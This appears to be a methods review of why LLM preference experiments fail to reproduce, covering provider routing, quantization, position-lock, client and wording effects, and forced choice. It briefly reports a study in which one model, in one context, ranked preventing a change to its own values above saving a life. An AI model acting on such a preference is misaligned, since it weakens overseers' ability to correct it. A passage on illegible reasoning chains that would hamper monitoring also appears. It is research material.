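Researchers who lack the hardware for a large open model can pay a provider to run it, often through a routing service such as OpenRouter. They name the model they want, and the service chooses which provider handles each request. Because providers' copies of the model can differ, the experiment may measure a mixture of slightly different models, in proportions that can change from day to day.

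### How a request reaches a provider

OpenRouter's *Models & Routing* describes the default routing rules. The service first passes over providers that have had significant outages in the last 30 seconds. It then picks one of the cheapest remaining providers at random, with probability inversely proportional to the square of the price. If that provider returns an error, the service tries another.

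Suppose that providers A, B and C charge $1, $2 and $3 per million tokens. Their weights, the inverse squares of their prices, are 1, 1/4 and 1/9, so A gets about 73% of the requests, B 18% and C 8%. If B has an outage, A's share rises to 90% and C's to 10%. If B instead halves its price, A and B get about 47% each. The researcher's code and the model's name are the same in all three cases.

Researchers can also ask for the provider that generates text fastest or starts replying soonest. OpenRouter measures both over the last five minutes, so the choice may change as other customers' traffic rises and falls. If a request sets a maximum reply length, OpenRouter uses only providers that support replies of that length. Users can also change their account settings to set a default sort order, exclude providers or reject those that store data, so two researchers who run the same code from different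 accounts may reach different providers.

OpenRouter also lets researchers list backup models, which it tries if the first model's providers fail. A refusal by a moderation filter counts as a failure. In a preference experiment, questions about deaths or violence are the most likely to trigger such a filter, so a second model might answer only those pairs. Each response includes the name of the model that produced it, but a researcher who didn't save that field wouldn't notice the switch.

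### What can differ between providers

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied the records of AI Ping, a routing service they work for. In the last quarter of 2025, 23 of the 29 providers on AI Ping offered DeepSeek-V3.1. Listed prices varied less than speed, context length (how much text the model can take in) and error handling. They argue that customers are buying a service that depends on the provider and the date as well as the model. They did not test whether the providers' answers differed.

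Answers might differ because providers store a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, at different levels of precision. Most models use 16-bit weights. A provider can save memory by quantizing them, or rounding them to 8 or even 4 bits, and 4 bits can distinguish only 16 values. By default, OpenRouter spreads requests over providers at every level of precision, including some whose precision is listed as "unknown". Quantization affects every answer to a question in much the same way, unlike the rounding differences caused by changing batches, which vary from one request to the next. If quantization reduces the logit gap between two options from 0.4 to zero, the choice rate falls from 0.60 to 0.50, and repeating the question won't correct the shift.

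The provider's software also wraps each question in a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. An outdated template gives the model a prompt unlike those it was trained on. The research group Epoch AI lists outdated templates and different inference engines among the reasons that scores differ between providers. In the tests by Pape and colleagues, changing only the engine moved one score by 16.6 points.

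Epoch AI also ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond, a science test, through different providers, and every model's results varied by provider. Some providers returned empty replies or cut replies off before they reached the advertised limit. For OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, Amazon Bedrock did not receive the correct reasoning setting from OpenRouter, so all three reasoning levels performed the same. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and then counted them as wrong answers, so part of the difference between providers comes from failed requests rather than the quality of the model's answers.

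If a provider cuts off a reasoning model before it reaches the answer letter, the result depends on how the researcher treats missing answers. Zhou and Ackerman count a missing answer as half a vote for each option, so a provider that cuts off a fifth of the replies would lower a choice rate from 0.80 to 0.74. Dropping the missing answers instead would mostly remove replies in which the model reasoned at length, and these may be the ones where it prefers the two options almost equally.

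Providers also differ in which settings they support. By default, OpenRouter can send a request to a provider that doesn't support all of its parameters, and the provider will ignore the unsupported ones. If one provider applies a temperature of zero and another samples at its own default, the data will contain both greedy and sampled answers, even though the code is the same.

### A million repeated classifications

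*Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs* (Higton, Tucker and Barrie, 2026) measured how much labels vary in a task that resembles a preference experiment. Eight open models classified sentences from British party manifestos by ideology, 100 times per sentence, with requests sent through OpenRouter to 33 providers. The researchers also ran five model configurations on their own hardware, for a total of about a million classifications.

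Using an open model at temperature zero did not make classifications reproducible through OpenRouter, although social scientists often hear that it will. Depending on the model, between 26% and 92% of the sentences received the same label every time. The same task at temperature zero was perfectly reproducible on the researchers' own hardware.

Like Larsen's flip rates, these figures may make the models look less consistent than they are, because one different label in 100 makes a sentence count as inconsistent. The lowest figure could come from a model that gives the usual label almost 99% of the time, or from one that is close to undecided on most sentences.

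For five of the eight models, most of the variance arose within providers, so sending every request to one provider would have removed less than half of it. Batching is a likely cause of the within-provider variance. On the researchers' own hardware, their requests were not batched with other users' requests, which may be why runs there reproduced the labels exactly.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the choice of provider hardly matters for those five models. The variance of a single answer splits into two parts:

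$$\text{total variance} = \text{average variance within providers} + \text{variance between their rates}$$

Suppose two providers each answer half the requests, and the model picks a horse over a kayak 60% of the time at one and 50% of the time at the other. The variance within providers averages $(0.24 + 0.25)/2 = 0.245$, and the variance between them is $0.05^2 = 0.0025$. About 99% of the variance is within providers, even though their rates differ by ten percentage points. Collecting more answers averages out the variation within providers but doesn't remove the difference between them.

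Classifying manifesto sentences resembles forced choice, since the model has to pick from a fixed set of labels and a small change in the logits can change the pick. Preference answers at temperature zero could be even less stable than these labels. A manifesto sentence contains evidence about the right label, but a choice between a horse and a kayak has no correct answer, and adaptive designs deliberately select near-ties. Higton and colleagues report how often labels changed, which is a weaker guide to how far an average, such as a choice rate or the overall position of a party's manifesto, would move.

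### Testing whether two copies are the same model

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for checking a provider's copy of a model. The tester collects replies to the same prompts from the published weights and from the provider, then tests whether both sets of replies could have come from the same model.

To compare two replies, the version that worked best counts the positions at which they have the same token or character. Let $s_{PP}$ be the average similarity of two replies from the reference copy, $s_{QQ}$ that of two replies from the provider, and $s_{PQ}$ that of one reply from each. The test statistic is

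$$D = s_{PP} + s_{QQ} - 2s_{PQ}$$

If both copies are the same model, replies from different copies are as similar as replies from the same copy, so $D$ is close to zero. To find out how large $D$ could get by chance, the tester can shuffle the replies between the two sets many times and recalculate $D$ after each shuffle. If the real value is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the copies differ.

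For one-letter answers, the similarity is 1 if the letters match and 0 if they don't. With choice rates $p$ and $q$, the formula becomes $D = 2(p-q)^2$, or 0.02 for rates of 0.60 and 0.50. Detecting a difference of that size on a single pair with 80% probability takes almost 400 answers from each copy. Longer replies contain more information, so checking a provider can take fewer replies if they are paragraphs of ordinary text, even if the experiment uses single letters. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, a test using an average of ten 50-token replies to each of 25 prompts detected quantized and watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

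They then audited 31 endpoints, each one provider's copy of one model. The endpoints belonged to nine companies and served four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. The audit flagged an endpoint if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of the published weights in at least half of ten repeated tests. Eleven of the 31 met this criterion.

Every endpoint at Perplexity failed. Its Llama 3 8B differed from the published weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did. Its replies also seemed less varied than they should have been. In a preference experiment, an endpoint like that would exaggerate the model's preferences, as a low temperature does.

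All the endpoints at Together AI passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded the company and says that no provider saw the results before publication. Only two providers disclosed changes that could affect the output. Together AI mentioned quantization, and Fireworks AI mentioned semantic caching, which can reuse a stored answer when a new request resembles an old one. If such a cache is active, a researcher who asks the same preference question twenty times might get the same stored answer each time.

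The audit is too old to help choose a provider today, but its method is cheap enough to use before any large experiment. Testing one endpoint on one set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

### Accuracy checks since 2025

Later checks have mostly compared accuracy. In August 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b at different providers on mathematics competition problems, 32 times each. Scores ranged from 93.3% at the best providers to 36.7% at the worst (Willison, 2025, *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*).

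*Provider Variance* (Clark, 2025), an article on OpenRouter's blog, reports that the gap had narrowed considerably by September. Clark attributes the earlier gap to providers needing time to adapt their software to a new model, since the first scores came less than a week after the model's release. On DeepSeek 3.1, which had been available for longer, even a provider that used 4-bit weights scored close to the others. Clark also writes that OpenRouter doesn't believe any of its providers has intentionally compromised quality. OpenRouter has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Epoch AI also found that providers did worse with newer models.

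In the same article, OpenRouter also measured how accurately models called external tools and how often they called one when tools were available. Providers differed significantly more on these measures than standard benchmarks suggested. How often a model calls tools is a tendency rather than a skill, so it is more like a preference than a mathematics score is.

Artificial Analysis (2026) began publishing a regular index of endpoint accuracy in August 2026. It runs the official weights on its own hardware, scores each endpoint as a percentage of that reference, and publishes the commands it used. A year after gpt-oss-120b was released, some of its endpoints still scored 22% on a tool-calling test where the reference scored 37%. Some also produced far fewer reasoning tokens than others at the same setting. For GLM-5.2, the endpoints with the tightest output limits scored at most half as high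 as the reference on hard science questions. Most endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference within the margin of error.

Matching the reference model's accuracy is a good sign, but it is weaker evidence that an endpoint preserves the model's preferences. Suppose quantization reduces a logit gap by 0.4. On a question the model answers correctly with a gap of 5, accuracy falls from 99.3% to 99.0%, which no benchmark would detect. The same reduction lowers a choice rate of 0.60 to about 0.50, which erases a mild preference. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between how much two endpoints' replies differed and how much their accuracy differed on a programming test.

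### A finding that came from the provider

Choosing the wrong provider can produce a result that isn't about the model. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper by Arun Jose, reported that DeepSeek's R1 and two other open models often filled their reasoning with nonsensical phrases and random words before giving a coherent answer. That would make it harder to supervise models by reading their reasoning.

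In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (April 2026), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist reran Jose's R1 experiment with the same code but a different provider. R1 answered 100 difficult science questions three times each, and GPT-4o graded the reasoning, giving higher scores to less legible text. Jose's requests had gone to Targon, and nostalgebraist's went to Novita. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both providers used 8-bit weights.

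| | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

None of the Novita replies scored above 5 for illegibility, whereas Jose's paper scored 29.4% of replies above 7. DeepSeek no longer offered R1 itself, so nostalgebraist could not check the providers against an official copy and compared their accuracy instead. On the questions where Targon's reasoning had been least legible, 78% of Targon's answers were incorrect, compared with 48% of Novita's. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Targon, because the questions were chosen for Targon's poor legibility, but Novita was also more accurate across all the questions.

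Jose called the evidence "pretty convincing" and accepted that the paper did not properly support some of its claims because bad hosting had contaminated the results. He wrote that he should have tested the model's capabilities at several providers instead of relying on OpenRouter's labels. He still found other results in the paper interesting and thought those for the Qwen model were probably less sensitive to the provider.

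Targon answered every R1 request in the run that nostalgebraist examined, although the settings also allowed a second provider. Mixed routing therefore did not cause the gibberish, and restricting requests to Targon would have reproduced it. By April 2026, the run could no longer be repeated at Targon because only Novita and Microsoft's Azure still offered R1 through OpenRouter. In a first attempt to repeat it using both, many of Azure's replies had no final answer, apparently because the model reached its token limit while reasoning.

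### Why more answers don't solve the problem

Differences between providers average out in a large sample only if the mix of providers stays the same. Take again a model that picks the horse at a rate of 0.60 at provider A and 0.50 at provider B. If a share $w$ of the requests goes to A, the overall choice rate is

$$0.60w + 0.50(1-w)$$

This is 0.57 when 70% of requests go to A and 0.53 when 30% do. The four-point shift is the change in A's share multiplied by the gap between the providers, $0.4 \times 0.1$, so it doesn't depend on the number of answers.

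Collecting more answers can actually make things worse, because it shrinks the standard error around a difference that isn't real. Suppose a researcher runs the experiment once with each mix and compares the two runs:

| Answers per run | Standard error of the difference | Difference in standard errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.0 points | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 points | 1.8 | 0.07 |
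| 10,000 | 0.7 points | 5.7 | 0.00000001 |

With 100 answers the researcher would dismiss the shift as noise, but with 10,000 it would look like overwhelming evidence that the model had changed or that a new prompt had worked.

Ordinary events can cause such changes in the mix. In the example with three prices, B's price cut reduced A's share by about 26 points. An outage in the middle of a run can have a similar effect, and the damage is harder to spot in an adaptive design. The close pairs come later, so if the provider changes halfway through, one provider will have answered most of the easy questions and another most of the hard ones.

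Comparing two models adds another problem, because each model has its own set of providers. One model's requests might go mainly to a provider with 4-bit weights and the other's to a provider with 16-bit weights. Repeating the experiment under the same conditions would then give the same difference between the models, even though part of it comes from quantization.

### Fixing and recording the provider

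OpenRouter lets users override its default routing. For an experiment, the most useful settings are:

| Setting | Default | Value for an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| `only` or `order` | No restriction | The full name of one endpoint |
| `allow_fallbacks` | On | Off, so that a request fails instead of going elsewhere |
| `require_parameters` | Off | On, to exclude providers that would ignore a setting |
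| `quantizations` | Any precision | The precision of the published weights, if a provider offers it |

The endpoint's full name matters because one company may run several copies of a model. On OpenRouter, the name "deepinfra" covers both DeepInfra's standard and "turbo" endpoints, and "google-vertex" covers every region where Google hosts the model. OpenRouter also merges a request's list of allowed providers with any account-wide list, so researchers should check the records to see where their requests went.

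With fallbacks off, an outage produces errors instead of answers from another provider. The researcher can wait and resend the questions to the same endpoint. This is slower, but the researcher can see which answers are missing.

AI safety researchers disagree about how much a fixed provider guarantees. Some argue that outsiders can't verify what a provider runs, so researchers can trust only a copy on hardware they control. Critics find this too suspicious because they think large companies are very unlikely to replace a model secretly. The critics are probably right about motives, but many of the problems that Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis found look like bugs or cost-saving limits, and an accidental fault changes a choice rate as much as a deliberate one. Using a fixed provider removes the variation caused by switching, but the provider can still update its software, and the variation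 within providers that Higton and colleagues measured remains.

It also makes the first choice of provider more important, as the R1 case shows. Before the main experiment, a researcher can send a few hundred of the questions to several providers and to a trusted copy of the model, such as the developer's own service or a copy run on a briefly rented machine. A provider whose choice rates clearly differ from the rest is a poor one to use. Price and advertised precision are less reliable guides, since Targon and Novita apparently used the same precision.

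Recording the provider of every request takes almost no effort and allows a researcher to correct some problems afterwards. In the example with two providers, the records would show choice rates of 0.60 and 0.50 in both runs. Weighting the providers equally would then give 0.55 each time, removing the false difference. Without the records, a researcher could not distinguish a change in the model's behaviour from a change in the mix of providers. Pape and colleagues recommend also reporting the routing policy and whether the service could retry requests or fall back to other providers. If the provider or model version can't be fixed, they advise describing the results as time-dependent. Higton and colleagues recommend publishing the raw responses with all available metadata.

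Sometimes a researcher wants to study the mixture of providers. Anyone asking how a model behaves for OpenRouter's ordinary customers should keep the default routing, record the providers and repeat the experiment on different days. The result then describes the service during that period.

### Interleaving requests and renting hardware

A researcher who compares two prompts, or two models at the same provider, can interleave the requests instead of finishing one condition before starting the other. Suppose provider A answers 70% of requests on Monday and 30% on Tuesday. If the researcher tests one prompt each day, the choice rates are 0.57 and 0.53. If questions for both prompts are sent in random order on both days, each prompt averages 0.55. With interleaving, changes in software or server load also affect both conditions about equally.

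Interleaving doesn't remove differences that last for the whole experiment. If two models run on different providers, each model still has its own provider's precision and chat template when the requests alternate. Interleaving also works less well if requests in one condition are more likely to fail, because the retries will come later and may go to a different provider. The researcher should therefore interleave the retries from both conditions too.

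Renting a machine and running the open model directly gives the most control. The researcher can choose the weights, engine, template and precision, and publish the exact commands, as Artificial Analysis does for its reference copies. This approach suits preference experiments because they consist of thousands of short questions, which the machine can process in large batches. The main obstacle is the size of some models. Gao and colleagues noted in 2024 that Llama 3.1 405B was so large that most users had to rely on providers. Closed models such as Claude can't be run on rented hardware.

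For a large model, a cheaper compromise is to run the full experiment at one fixed provider and repeat a random sample of the pairs on a rented machine. If the choice rates agree within sampling error, the comparison puts an upper limit on the size of the provider's effect. Ruling out an average shift of more than about two percentage points in either direction would take roughly 5,000 independent answers each from the provider and the rented machine, or 250 pairs with 20 answers per pair.

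## Option order, wording and access path

A researcher who fixes the provider, the software and every seed can get the same choice rates in every run without measuring a preference. The answers may depend on the letters that label the options, the phrasing of the question, or the program that passes the question to the model. If these stay the same, any error they cause repeats in every run.

### Position-lock

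A position-locked model that answers "B" 20 times out of 20 in both orders has a choice rate of exactly 0.50. A model that weighs the two options and has no preference also scores about 0.50, so the counterbalanced choice rate alone can't show that the first model responded only to the letter.

*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) reports this pattern in Claude Opus 4.8's answers to a dilemma about fairness. Claude Fable 5 changed the letter it chose when the options swapped places, and picked the same side of the dilemma 93% of the time.

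Even at temperature 1, a strong letter bias can hide a real preference. Suppose a model's logits are 1 higher for the horse than for the kayak, and 4 higher for "B" than for "A". Without the letter bias, the model would pick the horse 73% of the time. With it, the model answers "A" 4.7% of the time when the horse is option A and 0.7% of the time when the kayak is option A. Averaged over the two orders, it picks the horse 52% of the time, and in about a third of experiments all 40 answers are "B".

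The raw answers contain enough information to tell the cases apart. Let $a$ be the share of "A" answers when the horse is option A, and $b$ the share of "A" answers when the kayak is. Then

$$\text{choice rate of the horse} = \frac{a + (1-b)}{2}, \qquad \text{letter rate of "A"} = \frac{a+b}{2}$$

The locked model has a choice rate of 0.5 and a letter rate of 0. An indifferent model has 0.5 for both, and a model that always picks the horse has a choice rate of 1 and a letter rate of 0.5. Researchers need to publish the letter rate for each pair, because a model that always answers "A" for some pairs and "B" for others could have an average letter rate of 0.5.

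### How position-lock passes for weak values

Won and colleagues gave nine models 18 dilemmas, mostly in the form of trade-offs between two values, such as candour and care. The prompts were in Korean, and each model answered each dilemma 40 times, 20 in each order. To summarise how firmly a model takes sides, they used an extremity index. With $P_i$ as the choice rate for one side of dilemma $i$,

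$$\text{extremity} = \frac{1}{18}\sum_{i=1}^{18} 2\,|P_i - 0.5|$$

The index is 1 if the model always takes the same side of each dilemma, and 0 if every choice rate is 0.5. Six models scored between 0.77 and 0.95. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.48, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.34 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.06. Such low scores would normally suggest that these three have weaker values.

These three models were also the most position-locked. Won and colleagues counted a dilemma as locked if the model chose the same letter most often in both option orders. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was locked on all 18 dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.8 on 11 and Claude Sonnet 5 on nine. Across the nine models, the correlation between the share of locked dilemmas and extremity was −0.986.

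Most of that correlation follows from the definitions. A fully locked dilemma has a choice rate of 0.5 and adds nothing to the extremity index, while any other dilemma adds at most 1/18. Extremity therefore can't exceed the share of dilemmas that are not locked, apart from small deviations when the lock is imperfect. A model locked on half of them can score at most about 0.5, however consistent its choices are on the rest. Won and colleagues make this point and treat the correlation as only descriptive.

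Extremity on the unlocked dilemmas is more informative, at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.87 for Claude Sonnet 5. Selecting the unlocked dilemmas raises the score slightly by chance, but a fair coin would still score no more than about 0.2 on them. Both models therefore favored one option over the other on many of the dilemmas where the letter didn't decide the answer.

Some dilemmas would appear locked by chance. An indifferent model answering 20 times in each order would choose the same letter more often in both orders with probability 0.339, so it would appear locked on about six of the 18 dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.8 appeared locked on 11, well above that baseline. Claude Sonnet 5 appeared locked on nine, which could be chance, and Won and colleagues leave that question undecided.

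DeepSeek-V4-Flash's extreme score of 0.06 is also suspicious because it is lower than real indifference would normally produce. A fair coin would score 0.125 on average. Choice rates too close to 0.5 are a warning sign that researchers can check for even when a paper doesn't report the letters.

### The same model through different clients

The access path is the route a question takes to the model, including the client program, any instructions the client adds, and whether the model may reason before answering. Won and colleagues first asked the questions through the client people typically use for each company's models, such as the command-line program Claude Code for Anthropic's. They then repeated the questions through the companies' APIs, and again with reasoning allowed. The table gives extremity, with the number of locked dilemmas in parentheses.

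| Model | Original client | Direct interface | Reasoning allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 (11) | 0.66 (7) | 0.64 (4) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 (9) | 0.79 (5) | 0.67 (3) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.06 (18) | No usable answers | 0.63 (4) |

Repeating the experiment only through the original clients would probably have produced the same weak values. For the two Claude models, changing the client increased extremity the most. Reasoning was off before and after that change, so it can't explain the increase. Allowing reasoning further reduced the number of locked dilemmas but did not raise extremity. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is a reasoning model, and its original client left it too little room to reason.

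Changing the client moved Claude Opus 4.8's choice rates by an average of 0.31 per dilemma. Two runs of 40 answers each from an undecided model would differ by only about 0.09 by chance. GPT-5.5's choice rates moved by just 0.008 between its original client and the direct interface, but by about 0.25 through a third client, so OpenAI's models can also be affected by the choice of client.

The hidden instructions that a client adds are a plausible cause of the difference between Claude Code and the direct interface. When Won and colleagues added generic agent instructions to the direct interface, Claude Opus 4.8's choice rates moved by 0.17 on average, though not towards the results from Claude Code. Such instructions can therefore change the answers, but the experiment doesn't show what effect Claude Code's own instructions have.

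The instructions also changed whether the model answered. Through the direct interface, Claude Opus 4.8 refused to answer with a single letter in 74 of 720 cases, often because the choice depended on the situation. It never refused through Claude Code. In a separate run, adding the agent instructions reduced refusals from 85 to zero. A study that collected data only with the agent instructions would report a clear choice in cases where the model would otherwise have declined to choose.

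Refusals can create a false position-lock. The first version of Won and colleagues' software counted any "A" or "B" in a reply as a choice. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused to answer one dilemma, explaining that it couldn't reduce the choice to A or B, and the software counted the letters in those explanations. This made the dilemma appear locked. The apparent lock disappeared under a stricter rule that accepts only replies beginning with "A" or "B".

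### What survives the problem

Won and colleagues argue that disagreements in direction are still identifiable. They count one when two models score on opposite sides of 0.5, each by more than 0.1. A fully position-locked model, which always picks the option in the same position, scores 0.5, so position-lock can hide a disagreement but can't create one. Grok-3 and GPT-5.5 disagreed in this way on ten of the 18 dilemmas, which is hard to attribute to position-lock or sampling noise.

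Changing the access path can still reverse the direction of a model's preference. Claude Opus 4.8 fell on opposite sides of 0.5 on four dilemmas when only the client changed, and translating the dilemmas into English reversed two to six of them for each of eight models. Ten disagreements between two models are more than either change produced, but four could come from such changes alone, especially if the models ran through different clients.

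The paper recommends a five-step check:

1. Ask every question in both orders.
2. For each question, record whether the most common letter is the same in both.
3. Publish the share of locked questions next to every extremity score.
4. Treat a low score as uninterpretable until the locked share, with its uncertainty, has been compared with the share expected by chance.
5. If many questions are locked, also report extremity for the others, without presenting it as a substitute for the full score.

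The check needs no new data if a counterbalanced experiment has kept its raw answers. But a result that passes can still depend on the access path. Won and colleagues don't claim that the readings with reasoning are the models' true values, and there is good reason for that caution, since Claude Sonnet 5's readings were less extreme with reasoning than without it.

### Fifty ways of asking the same question

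Even when the model reads both options, small changes in wording can change the basis for its choice. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* with 50 paraphrases of "Which of these two names do you prefer?" They used baby names, fictional cities and numbers, for which there is rarely a right answer. For each kind of item, a model compared 200 pairs in both orders under all 50 wordings, for a total of 20,000 comparisons.

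All five models shared some tendencies. For example, they chose the higher of two numbers 70% to 79% of the time. The paper's title refers to a weaker tendency to prefer names with soft sounds (as in "bouba") to names with hard sounds (as in "kiki").

Wording accounted for between 1% and 20% of the variance in win rates, depending on the model and the kind of item, and its effect was statistically significant in 12 of the 14 combinations. Even a small share matters because, as with differences between providers, collecting more answers doesn't average it out. For Claude Haiku 4.5's preferences among numbers, the variance between wordings was 0.010, a standard deviation of ten percentage points.

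Position bias also depended on what the model was comparing. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the option listed first 82% of the time for names, but only 63% of the time for numbers. With one answer in each order, it must have chosen the first-listed name both times in at least 64% of cases, which counterbalancing turns into ties.

Blumer and colleagues also measured how well the answers under each wording fitted a single ranking, by estimating the smallest share of comparisons that would have to be reversed to remove every contradiction. When the options were numbers, this share was a third for "Which of the two numbers do you personally fancy?" and only 0.2% for "Regarding these two numbers, which one would you put first?"

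With the second wording, the model was evidently putting the numbers in numerical order, and the same wording made it sort names and cities alphabetically. This wording would still look far better by the usual standards, with a held-out accuracy close to 100% and almost identical rankings in every run. A researcher who tried several wordings and kept the most reproducible one would therefore have chosen the one that measured a preference least well. Consistency is useful for choosing between wordings only after someone has checked that they express the same question.

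### Choosing for a news article or a Reddit post

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether their utilities held under changes such as translation, different option labels and unrelated text before the question. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) later varied the task, asking five models to make choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog. They compared these choices with the ones the models made when asked the question alone. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing.

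In the first experiment, models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has "better vibes" and which is more democratic. For every model, trait and pair of contexts, Trhlik and colleagues tested whether the choices differed between the two contexts. They did in 37% of the 300 cases. For Llama 3.3 70B, they also ran the test with paraphrased questions and with different temperatures:

| What changed | Significant differences | Expected by chance at the 5% level |
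|---|---|---|
| Context | 22 of 60 (37%) | 3 |
| Wording | 3 of 30 (10%) | 1.5 |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) | 7.5 |

The result for temperature is what chance alone would produce. The result for wording is also compatible with chance, since three or more false positives would occur in 30 independent tests about 19% of the time. Only context had a clear effect on this model. The percentages show how often a test detected an effect, not how large the effect was.

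The weak effect of wording seems to conflict with Blumer and colleagues' results. One likely reason is that their questions didn't specify a basis for choosing, so "prefer", "champion" and "put first" could each suggest a different one. Asking which country is more democratic already specifies what to compare. If this is right, wording matters most in broad preference questions, the kind used in utility experiments.

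All five models leaned more towards countries in the Global South when writing a video blog, and more towards the Global North when given the bare question, compared with their own averages. A study that uses only the bare question therefore can't treat its result as the model's average behaviour.

The second experiment fitted utilities to 50 outcomes, including lives saved, money and changes to the AI itself. Rankings from different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, but 61% of outcomes still changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts after correcting for the number of tests. With the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to its own values above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for none of them with the news article, the Reddit post or the bare question.

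Trhlik and colleagues also divided the utility of one outcome by that of another, with the utility of "no change" set to zero. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest of the five ratios was 2.47 times the smallest. Some of this spread must be noise, because five noisy estimates would differ even if the true ratio were the same. Noise alone would produce a spread of 2.47 if each ratio were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. Errors that large are unlikely for most outcomes, which each received 980 votes per context, but plausible when the utility in the denominator is close to zero. Fitting utilities to two separate runs in the same context would show how much of the spread is noise.

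The factor of 2.47 also can't be applied directly to the ratio of ten American lives to one Japanese life, because that ratio came from fitted curves, while Trhlik and colleagues divided the utilities of single outcomes. Their results make it doubtful that the ten-to-one ratio would be the same in a Reddit post, but they don't give a margin of error for it.

Whether the effect of context counts as unreliability depends on the claim. A model that picks different countries for a video blog and a news article may be adapting to the audience, as a human writer would. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the model's preferences change or only its guess about what the user wants. Either way, a reproducible result from the bare question can be a poor predictor of what the model will choose in a different task.

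### Allowing the model to have no preference

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) challenge the claim about lives most directly, in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They asked GPT-4o which of two people from different countries it would prefer to save. They tested every pair of the 11 countries from the original analysis in both orders, three times each, at temperature 1. The model answered on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle in one version, and on a four-point scale that made it lean one way in the other.

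On the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose "No preference" for all pairs, so every country scored 0.50. On the four-point scale, it again ranked some countries above others. Khan and colleagues conclude that the forced choice created much of the apparent hierarchy, and caution against calling it a deeply ingrained bias.

The ranking returned when the model had to choose, so the two results don't contradict each other, although this is often described as a failed replication. Suppose the logit for one country is 0.4 higher than for another, and the logit for "No preference" is 8 higher than for the second country. The model then answers "No preference" 99.9% of the time and appears neutral. If the researcher removes that option and nothing else changes, the model shows a mild preference, picking the first country 60% of the time.

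The study therefore shows that the two formats measure different things, and both results could be reproducible. The forced choice measures which way the model leans when it can't abstain. The five-point scale measures whether it will state a preference at all, and developers may have trained it not to on such a sensitive subject. The forced choice is the better guide to how a system would behave if it had to rank patients for a single hospital bed, but it is poor evidence that GPT-4o would rank people by nationality when it could treat them equally.

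Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so they did not test the ten-to-one figure. But they did show that interpreting any such figure requires knowing whether the model could abstain.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence about what forced choices reflect when a model would otherwise abstain. In the study, 24 models compared 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then chose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas involving those values. When the direct comparisons allowed "Equal Preference" or "Depends" as answers, the models gave one of them between 48% and 100% of the time.

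Dropping those neutral answers made the remaining comparisons better predictors of the forced choices in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. This suggests that many of the forced answers to the direct comparisons were close to arbitrary and had obscured preferences that carried over to other situations. When the models could also abstain in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because too few clear choices remained to rank the values.

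A preference experiment can present the same pairs both as forced choices and with an option to abstain. The forced choices give the direction of each preference, and the optional ones show which preferences the model will state when it doesn't have to. If two models differ mostly on pairs where both would abstain, researchers should describe the difference more modestly than if the models differ on pairs where both take sides.

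### Choices that no single ranking explains

All the utility models described so far assume one ranking plus random noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tests that assumption. Seven open models compared every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. The researchers used four wordings and both option orders, and labelled the options with random letters.

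If a model chooses according to a single ranking with independent noise, and it usually picks A over B and B over C, then it must pick A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b broke this rule. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete. The models produced more of these violations than the researchers' simulations of a single ranking produced by chance. The excess remained when the researchers looked at one wording and one option order at a time, so it didn't come from mixing different prompts.

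A mixture of rankings can produce such cycles even if each ranking is consistent. Suppose a model follows one of three rankings with equal probability: A–B–C, B–C–A or C–A–B. A then beats B two times out of three, B beats C two times out of three, and C beats A two times out of three. The paper generalises this idea by giving each ranking $k$ a weight $\pi_k$, a set of log strengths $\lambda$ and a share $\alpha_k$ of purely random picks:

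$$P(i \succ j) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + \frac{1-\alpha_k}{1+e^{-(\lambda_{ik}-\lambda_{jk})}}\right]$$

The researchers allowed up to five rankings and tested the model on pairs left out of the fit. It usually predicted these at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ranking did, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and the half-lives. On the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

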